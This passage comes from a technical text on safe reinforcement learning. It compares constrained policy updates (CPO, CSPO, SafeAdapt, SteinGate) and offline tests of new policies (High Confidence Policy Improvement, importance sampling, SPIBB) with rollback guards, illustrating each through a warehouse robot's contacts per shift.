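CPO's surrogate weights the fast driving by how often the *incumbent* enters the aisle, so it predicts an increase of about 0.15 contacts per shift, to 1.65. The true increase is about 4.9, to 6.4. The trust region doesn't prevent this at a common setting of δ = 0.01. Both changes are drastic, but they affect so few of the situations that the incumbent visits that the average KL divergence over all 500 decisions is only about 0.003.

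### What the bound permits

Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how wrong such a prediction can be. If the update satisfies both conditions, then

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1−γ)²

where ε is now the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy's actions have in any situation. The last term is the permitted excess over the limit. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, it is

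√0.02 × 0.99 × 1 / 0.0001 ≈ 1,400.

If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 100. The theorem's upper bound of about 1,400 plus d is therefore too loose to be useful.

| γ | Permitted excess (δ = 0.01, ε = 1) | Largest possible discounted cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 12.7 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1,400 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 141,000 | 1,000 |

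The excess shrinks in proportion to ε. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 it is about 14, which is only slightly useful to an operator whose limit is 2. The designer also cannot choose ε, because it depends on the candidate policy and on the worst of all situations, including those the robot has never recorded.

CPO's bound has one advantage over the theorem about Or's controller, which permits an increase that grows with every accepted step. CPO estimates J_C(π) again in each round, so the excess does not add up across updates, provided that each round has a candidate that meets both conditions.

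Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update, which guarantees that the true cost stays within the limit by adding to the predicted cost a penalty for distance from the current policy. In practice, CPO gives up this guarantee because the steps would be too small to learn from. For example, if the discounted cost is 1.5, the limit is 2, and the predicted change is zero, then with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 the strict version allows an average KL divergence of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹, nearly eight million times smaller than 0.01.

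Even the loose guarantee assumes that the learner knows the advantages exactly. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that CPO's bounds leave out the error from estimating advantages and costs from a limited number of episodes. CPO can still be safe in practice, and in Wagner and colleagues' experiments it solved the hopping task with no cost. But that result doesn't follow from the theorem, and an operator still has to measure a particular candidate's cost to know whether it is within the limit.

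For a task with no discounting, the bound is useless, since γ = 1 makes its denominator zero. Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2023), in *ACPO*, derive a replacement for tasks that run indefinitely, where J_C is the average cost per step. Their bound on the increase in cost is the surrogate plus

2σε · E[ D_TV ]

where D_TV, the total variation distance, is another measure of how much the action probabilities differ, and σ measures how slowly the environment forgets its past. If its effects linger for about 100 steps, σ is roughly 10. At δ = 0.01 the average D_TV is at most 0.071, so with ε = 1 the extra term is about 1.4 per step, when a step can cost at most 1. With ε = 0.1 it is 0.14, which is at least informative. The proof also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other under every policy. A robot that can break itself beyond repair violates that assumption, and it is the robot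 that most needs the guarantee.

### The line search is a small rollback

CPO solves its optimisation problem approximately, because a network has too many weights for an exact solution. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the simplified form, which treats return and cost as linear in the weights and the KL divergence as quadratic. CPO then solves this form for the best step. Because the linear and quadratic functions are approximations, that step may violate the constraints it was meant to satisfy.

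A backtracking line search checks each update before accepting it. The program tries the full step and computes the surrogate return, the surrogate cost and the KL divergence. If any of them fails its condition, the program goes back to the old weights and tries a shorter step in the same direction, for instance half as long. It repeats this up to a fixed number of times. If no step passes, it usually keeps the old weights for that round.

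A backtracking line search has the same structure as a rollback guard. CPO and the method of Tangri and Calliess both include one, and Agnihotri and colleagues report that their version improves the performance of their algorithm, ACPO.

A line search evaluates the candidate on data recorded from the incumbent, whereas a rollback guard runs the candidate itself. The line search therefore needs no extra shifts, and a rejected candidate never controls the robot. On P3 it does better than any guard that lets candidates act. But it relies on the same surrogate that missed the narrow aisle, so it would compute a predicted cost of 1.65 there and accept the candidate. A rollback guard that ran 20 test shifts would count about 128 contacts, compared with the incumbent's 30, and would reject the candidate only after those contacts had happened.

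### Recovery steps

Sometimes the current policy already exceeds the cost limit, and no policy inside the trust region satisfies it. CPO's update problem then has no solution. A rollback guard would load an earlier policy at this point, but CPO and its descendants take a recovery step, which adjusts the unsafe policy to lower its cost.

Tangri and Calliess set out a recovery rule in detail for their method, which they call Canary. It limits the probability of a bad episode, as well as the average cost. The requirement is that an episode's cost exceeds a limit ℓ with probability at most p, and they use p = 2%. To enforce it, Canary relies on Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large value using only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost. The resulting condition is

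(1/p − 1)·σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)²

together with μ ≤ ℓ. For p = 2% the bracket on the left is 49, so the mean has to lie at least seven standard deviations below the limit. The robot that hits something 40 times in every twentieth shift satisfies an average limit of 2, but its standard deviation is 8.7. With ℓ = 10 its mean is less than one standard deviation below the limit, so Canary would reject it.

In each round Canary checks what it can reach within the trust region, going by the surrogates:

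- If some policy meets both conditions, it takes the one with the highest predicted return.
- If policies can meet the condition on the mean but not the one on rare episodes, it ignores return and gets as close to the second condition as it can while keeping the first.
- If no policy can meet even the condition on the mean, it reduces the mean cost as far as possible.

None of the three updates guarantees that the new policy satisfies the requirement. For the last, Tangri and Calliess prove only that the mean cost will rise by no more than an amount of the same form as CPO's excess, so in the worst case a recovery step can make the policy more dangerous.

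Canary was tested on three simulated tasks, with 30 runs of each: a four-legged robot with a battery budget (EcoAnt), navigation around hazards (PointGoal) and a small grid with icy tiles (IcyLake). CPO was set to constrain the same probability directly, with a cost of 1 for each episode over the limit. The results cover the second half of training.

| Task | Episodes over the limit, Canary | Episodes over the limit, CPO | Return, Canary | Return, CPO |
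|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 0.2% | 3.0% | 81 | 203 |
| PointGoal | 1.1% | 6.0% | 4.0 | 12.1 |
| IcyLake | 1.6% | 4.1% | 0.67 | 0.96 |

CPO exceeded the 2% threshold modestly but persistently. Only 7% of its runs on IcyLake, and none on the other tasks, stayed within the threshold on average. Canary stayed within it in every run on EcoAnt and in 87% of runs on the other tasks. However, Canary earned a lower return, because Cantelli's inequality has to hold for every possible distribution of costs and therefore rules out many policies that are safe enough.

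Suppose the warehouse robot has reached 11 contacts per shift, and each recovery step removes 2. The robot then works four more rounds above the limit, at 9, 7, 5 and 3 contacts, whereas a rollback to the last safe policy would bring it down to 1.5 at once. In Sikchi and colleagues' experiments, BACKTRACK also recovered gradually.

Unlike rollback, recovery needs no safe incumbent, so it works at the start of training, when every policy so far has been unsafe. It also changes the policy in a direction that reduces the cost, whereas a learner restored to its old weights may make the same mistake again (P5). When a safe incumbent exists, restoring it and then taking a few cost-reducing steps seems better than either method alone.

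### Why a penalty weight overshoots

Many safe learners use Lagrangian, or primal-dual, methods, which rely on the penalty weight λ instead of a trust region on cost or a line search. The weight rises after a round over the cost limit and falls after a round under it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy may break its constraints while the weight is still adapting.

A toy model shows how far the policy can swing. Suppose the robot's contacts per shift, x, rise by 0.5 each round when there is no penalty, because hurrying delivers more parcels. A penalty weight of 1 exactly cancels this pressure:

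x ← x + 0.5(1 − λ)

λ ← max(0, λ + 0.5(x − 2))

Both lines use the values from the previous round, and x cannot go below zero. The system would stay at 2 contacts forever if it reached x = 2 and λ = 1 together, but it doesn't reach that point when it starts from 1.5 contacts and no penalty.

| Round | λ | Contacts | Contacts with CSPO's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
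| 4 | 0.75 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 1.44 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 2.19 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 3.17 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.40 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 0.40 | 0 | 1.5 |

The weight passes 1 between rounds 4 and 5, when the robot is already making about 3.5 contacts. It keeps growing as long as contacts exceed 2, so by round 8 it is three times larger than it needs to be. Contacts then drop to zero, the weight shrinks, and the cycle starts again. Because the weight depends on the sum of past breaches, it always lags behind contacts, both when they rise and when they fall.

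The last column adds the correction that Belouadah and colleagues propose in CSPO. It uses a larger weight whenever the policy is over the limit:

λ_eff = λ + α·w·max(0, g)

Here g is the predicted cost minus the limit, α (between 0 and 1) sets how much of the breach to correct, and w is 1 divided by the squared steepness of the cost, with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The extra term depends on the current breach, so it acts immediately. In the toy model, with α and w both equal to 1, contacts peak at 2.8 instead of 3.5 and never fall below 1.3. They still oscillate because the correction switches off as soon as the policy is back under the limit.

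The steepness matters because the same breach can need very different changes to the weights. When a small change in the weights alters the cost a lot, a strong correction would push the cost far below the limit and make the policy too cautious, but when the cost hardly responds, a weak correction would leave the policy in breach for many rounds. Belouadah and colleagues derive w from the shortest step that would bring the cost back to the limit if the cost were linear in the weights. Because the extra term vanishes for safe policies, they can also show that it does not change the solutions of the original problem.

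The CSPO paper reports faster recovery than other primal-dual and penalty methods on navigation and locomotion tasks. It also introduces three measures: how long a learner takes to become safe again, how much return it keeps in the meantime, and how often it violates the constraints during training. These measures would also suit a comparison of CSPO with a rollback guard, but nobody appears to have made one.

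### When the critic underestimates cost

CPO's predictions and CSPO's corrections depend on a cost critic, a network that estimates how much cost will follow from each situation. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that these critics systematically underestimate that cost.

The estimates come out too low because the learner picks the minimum of several noisy ones. Suppose two routes both lead to 2 contacts, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 1 or 3 with equal probability, so each estimate is right on average. A learner trained to reduce contacts picks the route with the lower estimate, which is 1 unless both estimates are 3. The lower estimate therefore averages 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5, half a contact too low. The critic then learns its estimates for earlier situations from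 these low ones, so the error spreads.

Gao and colleagues checked this by comparing critics' estimates with the average cost of 1,000 actual episodes. They tested CPO and a Lagrangian method with an improved rule for the weight, and in both the critic consistently underestimated cost during training. This is harmful when the critic underestimates some situations more than others, because the policy moves towards situations that look safer than they are. An error of the same size everywhere would have little effect on CPO's predictions, since an advantage is a difference between two values and most of the error cancels.

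MICE, a method from Gao and colleagues, keeps a memory of situations in which the agent incurred cost. When the agent comes close to one of them, MICE adds an artificial cost that grows with the number of similar situations in memory. This raises the critic's cost estimates in those regions, so the policy avoids them. To keep the estimates from becoming far too high, MICE compares them with costs from recent episodes and reduces the artificial cost when the estimates are higher. Gao and colleagues report far fewer breaches with similar return.

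A rollback guard should count actual events. A line search that uses an optimistic critic will accept a dangerous candidate, and a trust region only shortens the mistaken step. A guard that counts contacts in test shifts does not depend on the critic, so its errors at least differ from those of the method that produced the candidate.

### Choosing the kind of update with a safety test

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests the current policy's episodes and uses the result to choose the objective of the next update. If the policy passes, the update improves return within a trust region. If it fails, the update ignores return and only reduces cost. SteinGate shares the rollback guard's measuring and comparing steps, but after a failure it changes the next update's objective instead of loading a saved policy.

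The test compares the distribution of episode costs with a reference distribution that the designer has declared acceptable. SteinGate first divides each episode's cost by the limit and counts anything above 1 as 1. The reference distribution specifies what share of episodes should have no cost, what share may reach the limit and how the rest should be spread in between. For the warehouse, a designer might accept 1% of shifts at or over the limit, but the robot with nineteen clean shifts and one disastrous one has 5% of its shifts at or over it.

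The mathematics turns the difference between the two distributions into a bound on risk:

risk of the policy ≤ risk of the reference + B · D

where "risk" is the average of a function that is high for costly episodes, D is the Stein discrepancy between the policy's costs and the reference, and B is a constant that depends on that function and the reference. If the reference has a risk of 0.01, B is 1 and the designer tolerates 0.05, the policy passes as long as D is at most 0.04. Computing D requires only a sample of episode costs and a formula for the reference. It avoids fitting a curve to the few worst episodes, which Chemingui and colleagues consider too unstable while the policy keeps changing.

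The test has two weaknesses for a warehouse. It clips costs at the limit, so a shift with 3 contacts counts the same as one with 40. The discrepancy also reflects any mismatch with the reference, dangerous or not. Chemingui and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't distinguish an unrealistic reference from an unsafe policy, so a badly chosen reference could keep the robot in recovery indefinitely. On simulated robot tasks, they report fewer and milder breaches than competing methods, with competitive return.

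### A certified region of weights

The strictest form of prevention rules out unsafe policies before training begins. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) addresses the case of an agent that is safe on one task and has to learn another. The method computes a region of weights around the safe policy in which every policy is safe on the original task, and restricts training to that region.

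The method first lists every situation in which some action is unsafe and marks the safe actions in each. It then gives each network weight an interval around its current value. A verification technique called interval bound propagation calculates how low the probability of the safe actions could fall while the weights stay within their intervals. The method widens the intervals as far as it can while keeping this lowest probability above a threshold.

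If at most M actions are safe in any situation, the threshold for their combined probability is M/(1+M). Suppose three of a robot's four actions are safe. If their combined probability exceeds 3/4, at least one of them has a probability above 1/4 and the unsafe action has less than 1/4, so the most probable action must be safe. The test can also reject safe policies, such as one that gives the three safe actions 30%, 20% and 22% and the unsafe one 28%.

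Training on the new task can use any ordinary algorithm. After each step, the program moves any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest end. This is a kind of partial rollback that undoes only the part of the update outside the certified region.

Anisimov and colleagues tested it on two small grid worlds, with ten runs each. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes, and the new task moves the holes. Every method learned the new task perfectly. The table shows how the adapted agents then performed on the original task.

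| Method | Critical situations handled safely | Episodes without a fall | Reward on the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 88% | 10% | 0.00 |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 94% | 60% | 0.30 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |

In the second world, Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt again handled every critical situation safely, while the other two methods averaged 93%. Its reward on the original task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, and so did the unrestricted agent's. Staying in the certified region therefore protects safety but does not prevent a loss of return, so a monitor of return would still be useful.

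The guarantee is exact, but it covers only the original task, so the agent may fall into a hole on the new one as often as an unrestricted learner would. It requires a finite list of situations, and a warehouse robot with a camera sees far too many to list. It also requires a correct label for every unsafe action and an agent that always takes its most probable action, which excludes the random exploration that most learners rely on. The region may also contain no good policy for the new task. On an 8 × 8 lake, SafeAdapt did slightly worse on the new task than the unrestricted methods, and Anisimov and colleagues expect the region to become more restrictive as networks grow.

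### Prevention and rollback compared

The methods fail for different reasons:

| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO with a line search | The old data covers the situations that matter, and the critic is accurate | Expected cost stays below the limit plus an excess, which is often too large to be useful | Situations that the incumbent rarely visits |
| Penalty weights, including CSPO | The learner can tell which changes reduce cost | No limit on breaches during training | Breaches that occur before the correction takes effect |
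| SafeAdapt | A finite list of situations with known unsafe actions, and a safe starting policy | No labelled unsafe action on the original task after any update | Hazards of the new task, and loss of return |
| Rollback guard | Test episodes are tolerable and numerous enough, and the saved policy is still safe | A candidate that fails the test stops acting | Harm during the test, and declines that the test is too weak to detect |

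All of them depend on P1. If the bumper sensor doesn't register a near miss, CPO has no cost to constrain and the guard has no contact to count. Using both methods together doesn't correct this error.

On the other premises, the constrained update and the guard complement each other. A constrained update makes severely bad candidates rarer, which reduces the harm that P3 has to cover. The guard then catches some of the candidates whose cost the surrogate misestimated, such as the one that speeds through the narrow aisle. It also supplies the comparison with older policies that a trust region lacks. A trust region limits only the distance from the immediate predecessor, so many permitted steps can move the policy arbitrarily far. A guard that compares each candidate only with its predecessor can similarly accept a long decline.

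The combination still has drawbacks. Dasagi and colleagues object that a trust region blocks large improvements along with large mistakes, and the guard adds test shifts. Constraining the update isn't enough if even one erratic shift is unacceptable, because none of the usable bounds rules one out. The candidate must then first pass tests where it can do no harm, for instance in a simulator or on stored data from the incumbent.

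## Testing a new policy before it is allowed to act

The warehouse has recordings of every shift run under the incumbent policy, and a program can use them to estimate how a candidate would perform without running it. If the estimated performance isn't good enough, the incumbent stays in use. P3 therefore holds during the test, however bad the candidate is. P2 becomes harder to satisfy, because the recordings come from the incumbent rather than the candidate.

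CPO's line search also checks candidates without running them, but it relies on the surrogate that missed the narrow aisle.

### High Confidence Policy Improvement

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, set out the basic procedure. The user chooses a baseline return ρ₋, usually the incumbent's, and an error probability δ, such as 5%. The algorithm may return a policy whose true return is below ρ₋ with probability at most δ. It works as follows:

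1. The program puts a fifth of the recorded episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. It uses the training set to find one candidate.
3. It estimates the candidate's return from the test set and computes a lower confidence bound, a value that the true return exceeds with probability 1 − δ.
4. If the bound is at least ρ₋, it adopts the candidate. Otherwise it reports "No Solution Found", and the incumbent carries on.

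The split matters because a search over many policies will find some that look good by luck. If the program tested two bad candidates on the same data and adopted either if it passed, its chance of adopting a bad one could reach 2δ. So it tests only one candidate on the test set.

Step 2 searches for the policy with the highest predicted return among those predicted to pass the test. With few episodes, the search tends to overfit, choosing a candidate that looks excellent on the training set but fails the test. To prevent this, Thomas and colleagues restrict the search to mixtures of the old policy and a new one, as in conservative policy iteration. They choose the share of the new policy by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training set to check the result.

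### Importance sampling

Step 3 needs an estimate of one policy's return from episodes that another policy produced. Importance sampling provides it by giving more weight to the episodes that the new policy would produce more often. The weight of a recorded episode is

w = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

where the symbol ∏ means that the ratios for all the decisions in the episode are multiplied together. The estimate is the average of w times the episode's return. The program needs no model of the warehouse, because the environment's own probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out.

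Suppose a shift contains one junction, where the incumbent turns left or right with equal probability. A left turn leads to 10 parcels and a right turn to 6, so the incumbent averages 8. A candidate that turns left 90% of the time would average 9.6. Recorded left-turn shifts get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and right-turn shifts a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which makes the weighted returns 18 and 1.2. The incumbent turns each way equally often, so the weighted returns average 9.6, which matches the candidate's true average.

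However, the weighted returns vary much more than the candidate's own returns would, with a standard deviation of 8.4 parcels instead of 1.2. With 100 recorded shifts, the test set has 80. If half of those turned left, a t-test with δ = 5% gives a lower bound of about 8.03, and the candidate just passes. With 60 recorded shifts, the test set has 48, the bound falls to about 7.5, and the incumbent stays even though the candidate is 20% better. Rejecting a candidate that is good enough is called a false reversion, and it results in fewer parcels but doesn't hurt anyone.

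Longer episodes make the problem much worse, because the ratios multiply. With ten such junctions, a shift with ten left turns has a weight of 1.8 to the power of 10, or 357, while a shift with five turns each way has a weight of 0.006. The candidate would produce an all-left shift about 35% of the time, but the incumbent does so only once in 1,024 shifts. So 100 recorded shifts have a 91% chance of containing no all-left shift, and the estimate will usually be too low. When one does appear, the estimate is far too high. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) describes this as a heavy upper tail and notes that it makes confidence intervals hard to estimate.

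To isolate the effect of the weights, suppose every shift moves exactly 400 parcels, whatever the robot does. The table shows roughly how many recorded shifts the program would need for a standard error of 40 parcels.

| Junctions per shift | Candidate turns left 55% of the time | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 48 | 14,000 |
| 50 | 64 | 610 | 5.5 trillion |
| 500 | 14,400 | 33 billion | about 10¹⁰⁹ |

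The numbers grow exponentially with the length of the shift, and they grow faster the further the candidate is from the incumbent. A decision on which the two policies agree has a ratio of 1 and adds nothing to this growth. A robot that makes 500 decisions per shift can therefore still test a candidate that changes only a few of them, or changes all of them very slightly. Nearby candidates are easier to test, which is another reason to limit the size of each update.

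### Three bounds and their results

Thomas and colleagues offer three ways to turn the weighted returns into a lower bound. The first is a concentration inequality, which caps very large weighted returns and holds for any distribution. The second is the t-test, which assumes the average is normally distributed. The third is a bootstrap, which draws 2,000 new samples from the weighted returns, averages each one, and takes a low percentile of these averages after correcting for skew.

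One experiment compared the bounds on artificial data with a heavy upper tail, with the allowed error rate δ set to 5% and 100,000 trials at each sample size. The concentration inequality never gave a lower bound above the true mean, so it was far more conservative than the 5% limit required. The t-test's error rate was below 5% with small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% at every sample size, but neither it nor the t-test guarantees that rate for every distribution.

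On Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, the concentration inequality needed 900 episodes to find an improvement, or 400 with cross-validation. Thomas and colleagues also ran the whole procedure repeatedly, so that each accepted policy could be used to collect the next data. In these runs, the bootstrap could certify improvements after as few as 50 episodes. Fewer than 0.6% of the policies accepted on Mountain Car were actually worse than the baseline, compared with the permitted 5%, and there were no errors on a small grid world or on an advertising task built from a large company's data. Conservative policy iteration would have needed more episodes than the roughly 1,400 in the grid-world experiment to change the policy even once.

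These tasks are easier for importance sampling than a warehouse would be. Episodes in the grid world, for example, last at most ten steps. The repeated version also keeps ρ₋ at the *initial* policy's return. A later candidate must have a higher predicted return than every policy accepted so far, but its confidence bound only has to clear the original baseline. The guarantee protects against falling below the starting point, but the robot could still lose most of what it has gained since. The probability of an error can also grow over k rounds, to at most kδ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) gives this bound as a correction to the original figure of 2δ.

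The 2015 procedure tests a single number, but in a warehouse, both parcels and contacts need testing. *SNPL* (2025) restates the procedure for several "guardrail" outcomes. The program computes a lower bound on the improvement in each outcome and adopts the candidate policy only if every bound is above zero.

### The test inside a deep learning loop

Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, applied the same test to a neural network that drives a simulated car. PPO trains each candidate on a third of the recorded drives. The test uses the other two thirds to compute a 90% lower confidence bound on the candidate's return, using importance sampling and the bootstrap. If this bound exceeds the incumbent's estimated return, the candidate becomes the incumbent. If not, the incumbent gathers more data while the learner continues from its current weights, so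 this is a deployment rollback.

The final return was 44.7% higher than ordinary PPO's when a truck cut in, 108.2% higher when the car in front braked hard, and 64.4% higher in normal motorway traffic. Return also rose steadily during training, while PPO's fluctuated. Hu and colleagues call this monotonic improvement, but a 90% confidence level allows an error in one test out of ten, and a steady rise in return doesn't prove that every accepted candidate was better.

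The comparison may make the method look better than it is. In the published pseudocode, only the driving done for training, a third of the total, counts towards the step limit. If the learning curves use the same count, the guarded learner drove about three times as far as they show.

The test also compares each candidate only with the incumbent, and the first incumbent was a network with random weights. Early in training, the simulated car crashed into the truck. A real car needs a tolerable policy from the first day, because the incumbent drives while the program collects its data. Hu and colleagues therefore use a hand-written driving policy whenever the learned one would do worse. Their test checks a single return that combines speed, comfort, risk and collisions. A collision subtracts 20 points and each time step at the speed limit adds 1.5, so about 13 such steps offset a collision.

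### Copying the old policy where data are thin

A whole-policy test can reject a candidate because of a few situations about which the recordings contain too little. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) keeps the old behaviour in those situations and changes it elsewhere. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, start with a fixed set of recordings and the baseline policy that produced them. They count how often each action occurs in each state. If a pair of state and action occurs fewer than N times, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action:

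π_new(a | s) = π_b(a | s) whenever the count of (s, a) is below N.

The remaining probability goes to whichever well-documented action has the highest estimated value. Laroche and colleagues illustrate this for one state with four actions:

| Action | Estimated value | Baseline | At least N examples | SPIBB | Relaxed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | no | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 40% | yes | 0% | 0% |
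| 3 | 3 | 30% | yes | 70% | 80% |
| 4 | 4 | 20% | no | 20% | 20% |

Action 4 looks best, but that estimate is based on only a handful of examples and may be too high, so SPIBB does not change the action's probability. The relaxed version of SPIBB can lower the probability of an action with few examples, but cannot raise it.

SPIBB in effect returns to the old policy state by state. It discards only the changes that the recordings can't support, while a rollback guard discards the whole candidate, including its improvements. Suppose N is 20 and the warehouse has 10,000 recorded shifts. The incumbent has entered the narrow aisle about 100 times, which is more than N, so the new policy may enter it in half of its shifts. But the incumbent has driven fast there only about once, so the chance of fast driving stays at 1%. The expected increase is then about 0.05 contacts per shift, compared with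 4.9 under the unrestricted update.

### What the SPIBB guarantee is worth

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true return is no more than ζ below the baseline's. The permitted loss is

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N) · log( 2|X||A|2^|X| / δ ) ) − G

where V_max is the largest possible return, |X| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions, and G is the improvement that the new policy achieves in a model estimated from the recordings. A larger N makes the estimates more reliable but leaves the policy fewer places to improve.

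The first experiment used a grid world with 25 states, 4 actions, a maximum return of 1 and γ = 0.95. With δ = 5% and N = 20, one of the tested settings, the first term of ζ is about 128, which is useless when no policy can lose more than 1. N would have to be about 33 million to bring the term down to 0.1. As with CPO, the evidence for the method comes from its experiments.

Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random sets of recordings for this grid and looked at both the average and the worst 1% of the resulting policies. Ordinary learning from recordings improved on the baseline on average, but fairly often produced a disastrous policy, sometimes even from large data sets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data, and the learning algorithm based its estimates on those few lucky examples. The relaxed version of SPIBB stayed above the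 baseline even in its worst 1% of runs. The strict version, the only one with a proof, did slightly worse, and the 2015 procedure was also nearly safe.

A robot with a camera never sees exactly the same state twice, so it has no counts to compare with N. In a simulated helicopter task, Laroche and colleagues replaced the count with a measure of how many recorded states were close to the current one. Over 300 runs, a standard deep learning method produced policies that were considerably worse than the baseline on average. SPIBB improved the average, and with N of at least 8 it also improved the worst 10% of runs. Distance between states made sense for a helicopter's position and speed, but it makes much less sense for camera images, where a person stepping into the aisle may change only a few pixels.

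The hard cut-off at N is also somewhat arbitrary, since an action with 19 examples is hardly less certain than one with 20. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with a budget for each state:

Σₐ e(s, a) · |π_new(a | s) − π_b(a | s)| ≤ ε

Here e(s, a) is an error bound that shrinks as the number of examples grows. Suppose ε is 0.1, two common actions have error bounds of 0.05 each, and a rare one has an error bound of 0.5. The new policy can move all of its probability from one common action to the other, because 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. It can move only about 18% from a common action to the rare one. A trust region, by contrast, limits changes equally whether or not the data support them.

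Nadjahi and colleagues claim a guarantee for this method too, but the general version needs an extra assumption about how uncertainty spreads from state to state. They report that the method had better average return and safety than SPIBB in their experiments.

### Falling back first and testing afterwards

A whole-policy test and a state-by-state fallback can be used together. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines them for one-step decisions with two options, such as whether to treat a patient. The method first finds a set of policies that perform nearly as well as the best one on the training data. Where these policies disagree, the new policy may abstain, in which case the baseline decides. The method then tests the combined policy on separate data and adopts it only if a lower bound on its improvement is above zero.

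A bonus for abstaining controls how often the baseline decides. The program tries five bonuses, starting with the smallest, and adopts the first combination that passes. Since five tests give five chances to pass by luck, each test uses an error probability of δ/5.

Sawarni and colleagues compared their method with two versions of the 2015 procedure and with a simpler method that tests the policy with the highest estimated return. They used artificial data with 200 to 5,000 cases, for which they knew the best policy, and varied both the noise and the baseline's quality. The mistake rate is the share of runs that return a policy worse than the baseline, and the improvement rate is the share that return a better one.

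With δ = 5%, the new method's mistake rate stayed at or below 5%. With 1,000 or more cases, it had a higher improvement rate than either version of the 2015 procedure, whatever the baseline's quality, and a larger average gain among the policies it accepted. With 500 cases or fewer, the simpler method did better than all the others.

Part of the gain probably comes from having several candidates. *CSPI-MT* (2024) points out that when the data are noisy and the improvement is small, the 2015 procedure's single candidate often fails the test, so the current policy stays in place. *CSPI-MT* instead tests several candidates at once, with bounds that hold for all of them together.

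The result does not carry over directly to the warehouse robot, because the experiments involved single decisions, each with only one importance ratio. The recorded policy chose each option at least 10% of the time, so no weight could exceed 10. The experiments therefore did not test the very large weights that can arise over a 500-decision shift.

### Actions missing from the recordings

Importance sampling can't assess an action that the current policy never takes, because the recorded data doesn't include it. Thomas and colleagues note that the method then underestimates the candidate policy's return. Their returns are never negative, so the missing episodes count as zero, the worst possible result. This error is safe for return because it makes the candidate look worse than it is.

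The same error is dangerous when estimating cost. Suppose the warehouse has only 1,000 recorded shifts and uses importance sampling to test the candidate that speeds through the narrow aisle. The incumbent drives fast there once in 10,000 shifts, so there is a 90% chance that no recording shows it. If none does, every recorded shift has a weight of about 0.505, and the estimated cost is 0.505 times the incumbent's 1.5 contacts per shift, or about 0.76. The candidate appears to halve the number of contacts but actually raises it to 6.4 per shift.

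The remedy is to score safety so that zero is the worst result. If a shift can have at most 50 contacts, the program can define the safety score as 50 minus the number of contacts. The incumbent scores 48.5. With the same recordings, the candidate scores 0.505 × 48.5, or about 24.5, so it fails. About half of its behaviour is missing from the recordings, and the test now gives that half the worst possible score.

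The incumbent's behavior therefore also limits what the robot can learn. If the incumbent always takes the same action in a given state, every other action there has a probability of zero, and neither importance sampling nor SPIBB can support a change in that state. Someone has to add variety deliberately, for instance by rotating between several accepted policies or by letting the incumbent occasionally take other actions that are known to be harmless. In the repeated version of the 2015 procedure, the policy with the highest predicted return always gathers the data, which does little to widen coverage.

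SPIBB depends more on the data's coverage than on which policy collected it. When Laroche and colleagues replaced the baseline's data with data from a policy that chose actions at random, SPIBB still did better than its competitors. But it was not completely safe when N was 10 or less and there were 20 or fewer episodes.

### Unknown probabilities and a changed warehouse

Calculating an importance weight requires the probability the old policy gave to the recorded action. A neural network policy can log this probability when it acts, but if people drove the robot, somebody has to estimate it afterwards. Errors in these estimates multiply, so if each estimated ratio is 5% too high, the weight of a shift with 50 decisions is more than 11 times too large. SPIBB avoids this multiplication, but it still requires the baseline's probabilities because it copies them.

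When the probabilities are unknown, Sawarni and colleagues estimate both them and the outcome of each option, then use the two estimates to correct each other. The remaining error depends on the product of the two estimation errors, so it is small when both estimates are reasonably good. Their proof covers single decisions, not long shifts.

The recordings also have to reflect the warehouse as it is now. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantee is only approximate if the environment changes, and more recordings don't help if they all predate the change. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) therefore tests the candidate's predicted *future* return against the existing safe policy's. A change in the environment can make the existing policy unsafe too.

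## Noise, rare failures and repeated tests

P2 requires the monitor to detect a decline from the data it has. Its result can be wrong by chance, even if the candidate itself works 20 test shifts in the warehouse as it is today and the monitor counts every contact correctly.

### False acceptance and false reversion

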